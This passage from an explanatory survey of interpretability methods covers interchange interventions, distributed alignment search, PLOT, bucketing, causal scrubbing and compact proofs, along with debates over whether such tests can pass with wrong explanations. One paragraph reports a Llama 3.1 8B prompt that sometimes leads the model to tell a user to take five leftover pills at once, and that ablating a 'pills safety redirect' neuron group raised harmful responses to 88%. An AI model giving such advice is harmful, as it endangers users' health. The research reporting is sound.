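The hand-made Dallas diagram made it possible to compare the automatic groups with human ones. With Dallas always as the target of the swap, the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, and the human groups for 38. The human groups strengthened an average of 4 features at a time, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the human-chosen features, the swap never worked.

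The 100 most influential features succeeded for only 6 states (12%). In an earlier version of this control, those features kept their group labels, so Birardi and Paulo could try the seven combinations on them too, and the success rate was 69%. They discarded that version because the control was meant to work without the labels. But the difference shows that success depends heavily on being able to choose a subset, so a stricter control would also give unlabelled features seven attempts.

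A convincing test of a supernode therefore needs a specific prediction made in advance, such as which new answer the model will give or which part of the circuit will stay the same. It also needs a comparison group of similar size, position in the network and influence, given as many attempts. Even then, success shows only that the group as a whole can have the predicted effect. Strengthening features many times over may also put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. Interchange interventions reduce this problem by copying values from a real input.

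Tests can also show that a group's label is misleading. In one swap from Windows to Oculus, Birardi and Paulo strengthened a group meant to represent the company. The model produced "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, instead of the founder's first name, "Palmer", so the group evidently represented the product more than the company.

Arora and colleagues found a similar case with a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to tell a user to take five leftover pills at once. Without any intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful. Switching off a group of neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as one would expect from its label. But switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", had the opposite effect, reducing it to zero. They did not compare these results with switching off random groups of neurons, so it is unclear how much of either change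 came from disturbing the model in general. With the first group off, 21% of responses were incoherent, up from 5%.

Patel and colleagues looked for the intermediate step in 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. Their method found a group for the right state or country in 97. Switching these groups off generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. The study also had no random comparison. The doubling result is stronger evidence than the switching-off result, because a general disturbance is more likely to spoil an answer than to improve it.

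A group's label can hold on one prompt but not on another. ADAG labelled one group "not[southern capitals]", meaning that it suppresses them, so switching it off should make those capitals more likely. The probability of "Austin" did rise, from 96.5% to 98.4%. On the corresponding question about Georgia, the probability of "Atlanta" apparently fell. It was 26.6% with this group switched off, compared with 33.6% when any of several unrelated groups was switched off.

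The right grouping can change with the prompt. Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for different states and found that 77% of the features shared between graphs stayed in the same group. Another 16% moved to a different but appropriate group, for example from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", and 7% moved to an unrelated group. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say 'during'" group would therefore need different members for different prompts, and testing it on one prompt would leave some members untested.

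## How is a proposed algorithm tested against a network's internal parts?

Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm with an interchange intervention, which copies part of a network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a general method that compares the effect of such a swap in the network with the effect of the matching swap in the algorithm.

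### One swap, step by step

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 Small to judge whether a sequence of six tokens satisfies a rule. The rule combines three conditions:

- o1: the third and fifth tokens differ
- o2: the first and sixth tokens differ
- o3: the second and fourth tokens match

The answer is true if (o1 and o2) or o3. The model learned to give the right answer 99.7% of the time, but it saw only sequences and answers in training, so it didn't have to compute the rule in this form. It could instead compute (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3), which always gives the same answer. The test looks inside the model to see which intermediate results it uses:

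1. Write the algorithm as a causal model. Here, o4 = o1 and o2, and the output is o4 or o3.
2. Choose an alignment, which is a guess about where the network holds a variable. For o4, this might be one direction in the activation at a certain layer and token.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. Copy the state at the chosen location from the source run into the base run, and let the rest of the network continue.
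4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, by giving o4 the value it has for the source.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Suppose o1, o2 and o3 are true, false and false for the base, so o4 and the output are both false. For the source, o1, o2 and o3 are true, true and false, so o4 is true. Replacing the base's value of o4 with the source's changes the algorithm's output to "true or false", which is true. The network passes if copying the state also changes its output from false to true.

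This pair can't show that the location holds o4 rather than the final answer, because both are true for the source. A source with the values false, false and true can distinguish them, because its o4 is false but its answer is true. Copying o4 should leave the base's output false, while copying the answer would make it true.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. In a small enough task, researchers can test every pair. Geiger, Lu and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three digits and an algorithm that adds the first two, then adds the third. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, swapping in the source's first sum should give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. If the outputs match on every pair for both intermediate variables,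 the algorithm is an exact constructive abstraction of the network.

Most tasks have too many inputs to calculate IIA exactly, so researchers estimate it from a sample. Someone who keeps sampling until the score looks good will overstate it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes evaluations whose statistical guarantees hold no matter when the researcher stops sampling.

### A swap that does nothing can score 81%

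A high IIA can be weak evidence for an alignment, because many swaps shouldn't change the output. Suppose that o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, independently. Then o4 is true for a quarter of inputs, and it differs between base and source in 3/8 of pairs. The difference affects the algorithm's output only if the base's o3 is false, so the swap should change the output in only 3/16 of pairs. If a researcher aligned o4 with a location that had no effect on the output, the network would still match the algorithm in the other 13/16 of pairs, for an IIA of 81%.

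One solution is to score pairs in which the variable's value changes separately from pairs in which it stays the same, as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) do in *PLOT*. A location with no effect would score badly on the first kind of pair and well on the second.

### Distributed alignment search

Early tests aligned each variable with a set of whole neurons. This can reject a correct algorithm because a network may spread a variable over several neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "x and y", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

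h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y
h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

To test whether h₁ holds x, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The hidden neurons have the values (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Changing x to 1 in the base should make the output true. But copying h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the output stays false and the test fails.

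The network does store x separately from y, but along a direction that combines both neurons. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first number with the source's now gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the output becomes true as predicted.

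In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The intervention changes the base activation to

h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace, meaning a set of directions. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. DAS compares the network's output after this swap with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The weights of the network itself stay fixed.

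Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on the earlier task of checking whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal, with four objects instead of 0s and 1s. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found an alignment for the algorithm's two comparisons that had an IIA of 100%. The best alignment they tried with whole neurons reached 73%. Chance is 50%, and the best DAS alignments reached only 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third, so the network had apparently combined the two comparisons by then.

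Their second experiment tested BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences such as "The people are not playing sitars" and "The people are not playing instruments". The algorithm checks whether the first noun implies the second, and reverses the answer if the sentences contain a "not". DAS again reached an IIA of 100%, in layer 9. The researchers then searched inside the subspace for "the first noun implies the second" and found a smaller one that held the identity of the first noun, with an IIA of up to 98%. This meant that the larger subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same search in the first network gave only chance results, so that network did store "these two are equal" rather than the objects themselves. An IIA of 100% therefore didn't show whether the network had already computed the variable or was only storing what it needed to compute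 it.

DAS requires the researcher to choose the size of the subspace. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size during the search, which made it practical to study Alpaca, a much larger language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used DAS to study how Llama does arithmetic with concepts that repeat in a cycle.

### Searching faster with PLOT

DAS also requires the researcher to specify where in the network to look. Researchers who don't know which layer holds a variable have to learn a separate rotation for every layer, and often for several subspace sizes in each. Chang and colleagues introduced PLOT in May 2026 to narrow this search by comparing the effects of swaps before learning any rotations.

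For each variable in the algorithm, PLOT records how swapping that variable changes the output across many pairs of inputs. It does the same for each candidate location in the network. Suppose that, over three pairs, swapping o4 makes the output true in the first and changes nothing in the others, so its record is (1, 0, 0). Swapping o3 makes the output true in the second pair and false in the third, so its record is (0, 1, −1). If swapping the state at some location changes the probability of "true" by 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the squared distance from that location's record is 0.02 to o4's record and 2.62 to o3's. The location is therefore a much better candidate for o4 than for o3.

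PLOT matches all the variables and locations at once using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another. It can split a variable's weight among several locations. It can also choose a layer first and then repeat the matching for smaller sets of directions inside that layer. The researcher tunes the number of locations and the strength of the swap on separate pairs, then measures the final IIA on new pairs.

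On the task with four objects, PLOT reached an average IIA of 99.3% in about 4 seconds, while DAS reached 99.7% in about 3 minutes. A harder test used Gemma 2 2B and multiple-choice questions. One question gives the fact that the sky is blue and asks for its colour, with four lettered answers to choose from. The algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter beside it. If the right answer is third in the source question, copying that position into the model's run on the base question should make the model give the letter beside the base question's third answer.

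| Method | Average IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| DAS on every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
| DAS on the layers that PLOT selects | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
| Masking | 85.7% | 15 minutes |

Masking is an existing method that chooses the directions to swap from a fixed set. It was nearly as accurate as PLOT alone and over four times as fast, so PLOT's main advantage here was in guiding DAS. In one run, PLOT matched the position of the right answer to layer 17 and its letter to layer 24, the order in which the algorithm computes them.

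### When an algorithm is right for only some inputs

IIA is an average, so an intermediate value doesn't show how the errors are distributed across inputs. Li and colleagues developed a way to separate the inputs for which an alignment works from the rest.

They demonstrated it on the six-token rule, starting with a deliberately crude algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found this variable almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, and also at an earlier location, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78%.

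The researchers then treated each input as a point and joined two points if swapping the state worked with either input as the base and the other as the source. They searched for a large group of inputs, which they called a bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs were joined. o4 was false for nearly all the inputs in this bucket and true for nearly all the rest.

This is what we would expect if the location holds o3 rather than the answer, because after a swap the network would combine the source's o3 with the base's o4. The crude algorithm instead predicts the source's answer.

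| Base's o4 | Source's o4 | Network's output | Predicted output | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Source's o3 | Source's o3 | 100% |
| True | True | True | True | 100% |
| True | False | True | Source's o3 | 50% |
| False | True | Source's o3 | True | 50% |

If the three conditions are independent, o4 is the same for both inputs in 5/8 of pairs and different in 3/8. The overall IIA should then be 0.625 × 100% + 0.375 × 50% = 81%, close to the 78% the researchers measured. The score was therefore neither noise nor evidence that the location roughly holds the answer. The second row of the table is weak evidence about the location, because the answer is always true when o4 is true, so even a swap with no effect would match.

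The split between the buckets points to the missing variable, o4. After the researchers added it to the algorithm, DAS found an almost perfect match for it at a later token in layer 7. DAS also found a weaker match in layer 5, so they repeated the procedure there. This time, o1 was always false in the main bucket, and a direct search confirmed that the location holds o1. Two rounds were enough to turn the crude algorithm into the full one, in which o1 and o2 determine o4, and o4 and o3 determine the answer. The result also favours (o1 and o2) or o3 over the equivalent formula.

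The researchers could recognise o4 and o1 in the buckets because they had written the rule. With an unfamiliar task, someone would have to work out what the inputs in a bucket have in common, and classifiers can help with this. Li and colleagues trained one on the truth values of the three conditions and another on SAE features, and both could predict which bucket a new input belonged to.

The second task used a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions. Each prompt had ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?". The proposed algorithm finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that position. If the source prompt asks about its second statement, copying the activation from the end of the source prompt to the end of the base prompt should make the model give the name in the base prompt's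 second statement.

Swaps in layer 15 worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The main bucket held mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the other bucket held mostly questions about the six in between. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by plotting the accuracy for each position, but here the swaps revealed it without anyone sorting the inputs by position.

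When the researchers used this rule to select new inputs, IIA was 90% and swaps worked in both directions for 81% of pairs. A classifier that used SAE features instead raised these figures to 98% and 97%. Position therefore explains most, but not all, of the difference between the buckets, and the model's own features account for the rest. These scores are informative because most swaps in the main bucket are between different positions, so they should change the answer.

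The third task was recalling which language people speak in a given city. The researchers used a variant of DAS on Llama 3.1 8B to look for a subspace that controls the language without changing the city's country, continent, time zone or other attributes. IIA was only 14.3% on new pairs. Splitting the inputs produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, but IIA was very low for the remaining cities.

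The high scores here are much weaker evidence, because swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", and so would a subspace that has no effect. Li and colleagues therefore don't count this as a partial success. They conclude that the search kept the other attributes intact only by losing most of the information about language. High scores in a bucket are good evidence for an algorithm only if swaps within that bucket should often change the output.

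All three examples involve one variable at a time. The researchers expect large, accurate buckets to be harder to find when an algorithm has several interacting variables, because the variables' errors may accumulate.

### Causal scrubbing

IIA tests one part of an algorithm at a time and leaves the rest of the network alone. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes how to test the whole explanation at once. The researcher states which parts of the network compute each variable, and everything else counts as irrelevant. The researcher then replaces as much of the network's internal state as the explanation allows and measures how much performance drops.

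Suppose that, according to the explanation, part A of the network computes o4, part B computes o3, and part C is irrelevant. For an input with the values true, false and false, the test makes three replacements:

- A gets its state from a random input for which o4 is also false, such as false, false, true.
- B gets its state from a random input for which o3 is also false, such as true, true, false.
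- C gets its state from any random input.

If the explanation is right, the output should still be false. The procedure works backwards from the output and repeats inside each part. For example, if A gets o1 and o2 from two earlier parts, each of those parts receives its state from another input that agrees on the relevant condition. A single run can therefore combine states from dozens of inputs.

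A more common way to test whether a part is irrelevant is to set its state to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argues that this tests the wrong claim, because later parts may depend on a state of roughly the usual size and variety, even if it contains no useful information about the current input. A state from a random input keeps that size and variety and removes only the connection with the current input.

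Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. In their explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. Specifying how the first two heads work gave 88%, specifying how the third works gave 84%, and specifying all three gave 72%. More detailed explanations allow more replacements, so they have more ways to fail.

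The second test was on induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The usual explanation was that one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head attends to a token marked "A". This explanation scored only 35% on text where induction is often useful. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the explanation so that the later head could compare three tokens in a row instead of one, and added several other routes for information.

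Scrubbing and IIA can give different results. IIA for o4 can be perfect even if nobody knows where the network computes o3, because the test leaves the rest of the network as it was. Scrubbing needs a complete account, so if the researcher thinks B computes o3 but the network uses C, scrubbing replaces C's state with one from a random input and the network starts to make mistakes.

An explanation can also pass scrubbing but fail an interchange test, because scrubbing swaps only states that should be equivalent. Suppose a researcher wrongly assigns o4 to a part that has no effect, but also lets the whole input reach the output by another route. Swapping that part's state between inputs with the same o4 leaves performance unchanged, so the explanation gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention would copy the state from an input where o4 is true to one where it is false, and the predicted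 change in the output would not occur. Scrubbing also compares average performance, so improvements on some inputs can hide mistakes on others, while IIA checks every pair.

A few months after publication, one of the method's developers wrote of its scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." It was unclear whether an explanation that scored 50% was mostly right or basically wrong. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who also worked on the method, said that the team had given up interpretability research partly because of the low scores. He thought few others had adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had supported existing explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic.

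### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

All these tests use samples of inputs, so they can miss rare failures, whereas a proof covers every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network is accurate.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 12 times as much as 38.

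Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, proves its accuracy without any explanation of how it works. With an explanation, far fewer cases need checking. Attention averages the contributions of the numbers, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the most harmful of them would alone. This means it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A still shorter proof also relies on the head giving little attention to much smaller numbers, and treats them all as if they were the most harmful one.

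| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

A good explanation gives a proof that is both short and tight, meaning that the accuracy it guarantees is close to the network's real accuracy. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Running the network on every input establishes its exact accuracy, but this proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% is short but uninformative.

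A proof is a stricter test than scrubbing because it has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible values, while scrubbing gives those parts a state from a random input. Some of the short proofs assume that the attention a number gets depends only on its size. Among the 151 models, those for which this was closer to the truth tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same type, which suggests that the guarantee reflects how faithful the explanation is.

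However, a good explanation can still yield a poor guarantee if the proof uses a loose bound. In the shortest proof in the table, a better way of bounding the sum of two quantities raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%. Someone who hadn't thought of the better bound might have blamed the explanation for the lower guarantee.

The bigger obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose 100 parts of a network each shift the score of the right answer by 0.1, up or down at random. The shifts mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. If the right answer usually leads by 5, the network is almost never wrong. But without an explanation of why the shifts cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 10, so it can't guarantee that the right answer wins.

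Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. The product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets, and the simple description in terms of size is very accurate for that product. To save more computation, the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the four small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would make the problem worse in networks with many layers.

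They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two further studies that used compact proofs, Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It recommends the method for assessing explanations found by other means, since it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The original experiments don't show whether the method can work for a language model, because they covered only a toy task and networks without MLPs. The researchers also couldn't find a shortcut for the step in which the head copies a number.

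## Can a test between levels pass when the description is wrong?

Researchers usually find an alignment map by training it until swapping internal states gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may therefore reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does.

### A map that can match anything

Distributed alignment search (DAS) only lets the map rotate the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map at each layer can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

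1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs put any layer of the network in the same state.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

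The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. The map recodes each state an input can produce so that every coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, input 7 might become (7, 7) and input 12 might become (12, 12). This is always possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. In the six-token rule, where the answer is "o4 or o3", the input determines o4, so o4 can now be read from any coordinate.

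Next, the map assigns o4 to the first coordinate. Swapping that coordinate from input 7 into input 12 gives (7, 12). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which network state the map translates it into. Suppose o4 is true for input 7, and o3 and o4 are both false for input 12. The algorithm predicts "true", so the map translates (7, 12) into a state from which the network outputs "true". The third assumption guarantees that such states exist, and there are enough of them to give every combination its own. Repeating this for all combinations gives an IIA of 100%.

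The network contributes almost nothing to this score, because the map computes the algorithm's answer and then selects a state that produces it.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones.

The first task was to check whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, IIA for the two comparisons fell sharply in the network's third layer, much as in the original DAS study. With a complex non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The evidence about where the network combines the comparisons therefore depended on allowing only linear maps. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks whose weights were still random.

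For one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the network's state did contain the first object's identity, so the researchers suspect that their map was too small to extract it.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model completes a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name. The researchers tested it on four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task during training.

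With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for all four models when their weights were random. Models with random weights can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's progress more closely and came near 100% only when training was complete. It was still sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

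Sutter and colleagues had measured IIA on new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the map's training data. When they used entirely different names for the final test, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps scored fairly high. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned about particular names rather than their order.

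### Is control enough for an explanation?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry about physical objects. They argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from an object's states to the program's states, then almost anything runs every program. David Chalmers replied that separate parts of the object must also match separate parts of the program and have the right causal relations to one another. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem meet even this requirement.

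In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion that, with unrestricted maps, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. An experimenter can use such a map to control the network, because it specifies which internal changes will produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. But they regard this notion of implementation as minimal and don't think it guarantees a good explanation.

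They illustrate the problem with a circuit that takes four binary inputs and solves the equality task. One part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Another part, D₁, records whether the first two inputs are equal, but nothing later uses it. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, both parts hold 0 because the first pair is unequal and the second is equal.

D₁ and D₂ match exactly when the last two inputs are equal, as they are here. One can therefore recode the circuit so that it seems to compare each pair and then combine the results. But changing D₁ alone has no effect on the output. To set the first comparison to "equal", an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 1 and rewrite the rule for D₂ so that D₂ depends only on the last two inputs.

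Geiger and colleagues argue that people hesitate to attribute the two-step algorithm to such a circuit because doing so would explain little. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest. A child who uses the two-step algorithm to solve the equality task with shapes and faces should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. An explanation that works only for the inputs used to find it doesn't support such predictions.

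Predictions about new inputs are more likely to succeed if the map uses representations that the network relies on. This is one argument for linear maps, since later layers can easily read information stored in a linear form. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, so a linear search can miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits on maps to depend on the kind of system and task.

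The experiment with new names supports their reply, since it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one. But it covers only one task and one model size. Sutter and colleagues also find the linear results more convincing, but say they can't give a formal reason for preferring them.

### Swapping through a dormant pathway

A test that uses a linear map can also pass when the description is wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activations along a single direction can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the variable.

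Suppose one part of a network stores two numbers, each along its own direction. The first is 1 if Tom is the first person named in the sentence and −1 if he is the second, but later layers don't use it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. The second number is 0 for every sentence, but a positive value would push the output towards one name and a negative value towards the other. They call this direction dormant. On ordinary text, neither number affects the output.

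Now swap the direction halfway between the two, v = (0.71, 0.71), from a source with the state (1, 0) into a base with the state (−1, 0). The source's value along v is 0.71 and the base's is −0.71, so the difference is 1.41. Adding 1.41 × v to the base gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, and later layers respond to it. The opposite swap gives (0, −1), so the output follows the source in both cases, as it would if later layers normally got the order of the names from this part. Swapping both numbers completely would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

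Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier concluded that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send information about the order of the names to later heads, and that the layer 8 MLP contributes very little. DAS nevertheless found a direction inside that MLP that seemed to hold the order. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, and how often the model's answer changed. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

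| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the model's main activation after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

As in the example with two numbers, swapping one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping the whole MLP activation. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. But the direction in the main activation kept most of its effect, so they consider it faithful.

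Disconnected directions are easy to find in an MLP. The layer 8 MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the main activation, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in every MLP between two components that communicate about a feature. They also think dormant pathways explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

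### The reply to the dormant-pathway argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, so by the usual measure, IIA, the search failed. They also note that a large percentage reduction in the lead can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead has halved but the answer is the same.

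But GPT-2's leads were much larger than that. It favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, so a 46.7% reduction would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters because several components often contribute to the same signal, and three such effects would together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair. It may not work for other facts, so it is weak evidence that the model has a misleading direction for the general task.

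The third dispute is about the test that removes the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a toy network that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it copies x. The third number carries the input, so (0, 0, 1) is the correct direction. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, they were left with (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this new direction from x = 5 into x = 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seemed to reject the correct direction.

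This result arises because the formula for the swap assumes a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. With the length corrected, the swap gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third number passes the test. The correction removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy larger. However, the misleading direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2). The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable.

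Wu and colleagues' general point doesn't depend on this example. The inputs determine how a network's state varies, and some of that variation may lie in directions that don't affect later layers. A faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part, so finding such a part isn't enough to reject the direction.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that IIA was 70% for the main activation after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP, and that the information about name order entered mainly through attention. The groups disagree about what a swap through a dormant pathway shows. It is a real discovery if the aim is to find ways of controlling the network, but it is poor evidence of how the network handles ordinary text, because it relies on states like (0, 1) that no text produces.

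### One network, several explanations

The toy network also shows that one algorithm can fit a network in many places. Swapping the third number makes the output match the source, and so does swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0). Any direction (a, b, c) of length 1 gives an IIA of 100% if (a + c)(2b + c) = 1, and infinitely many directions satisfy this equation.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the faithful and the misleading direction is artificial in this network, because rotating the three numbers swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components, such as an MLP and the main activation. Their case for preferring one direction therefore relies partly on treating GPT-2's components as natural units.

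Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity systematically. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Starting from a circuit and interpreting it did not guarantee a unique answer, because several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not either, because several algorithms passed the causal tests on one network and one algorithm could match different subspaces.

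Some of these explanations are compatible. On the equality task, one algorithm compares both pairs and then combines the results. Another compares only the first pair separately, then does the rest in a single step. The second is a coarser version of the first, so both can be true of the same network.

Explanations that always give the same answer can still be rivals, because they can use different intermediate results. Let a, b and c be comparisons that are each true or false. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer. But when b and "a or c" are both true, "a and b" can be either true or false, so a network that keeps only the intermediate results of the second formula can't be using the first.

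Sutter and colleagues tested both formulas on networks trained to give this answer. With linear maps, the second formula scored higher than the first, whose score fell towards 50% in later layers. With complex non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

### Do two networks share an algorithm?

If many descriptions fit one network, comparing the descriptions of two networks may not reveal whether the networks work the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a method that compares two networks without describing either. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

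Their method first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of one of its variants than to those of the other network. States count as similar if a linear function can turn one set into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time.

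Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If w is the average number of times per round that the variant is closer, the score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |w − 1|.

If the variant is closer in half of all comparisons, w is 1 and congruity is 1. If it is closer in 90%, w is 1.8 and congruity is 0.2.

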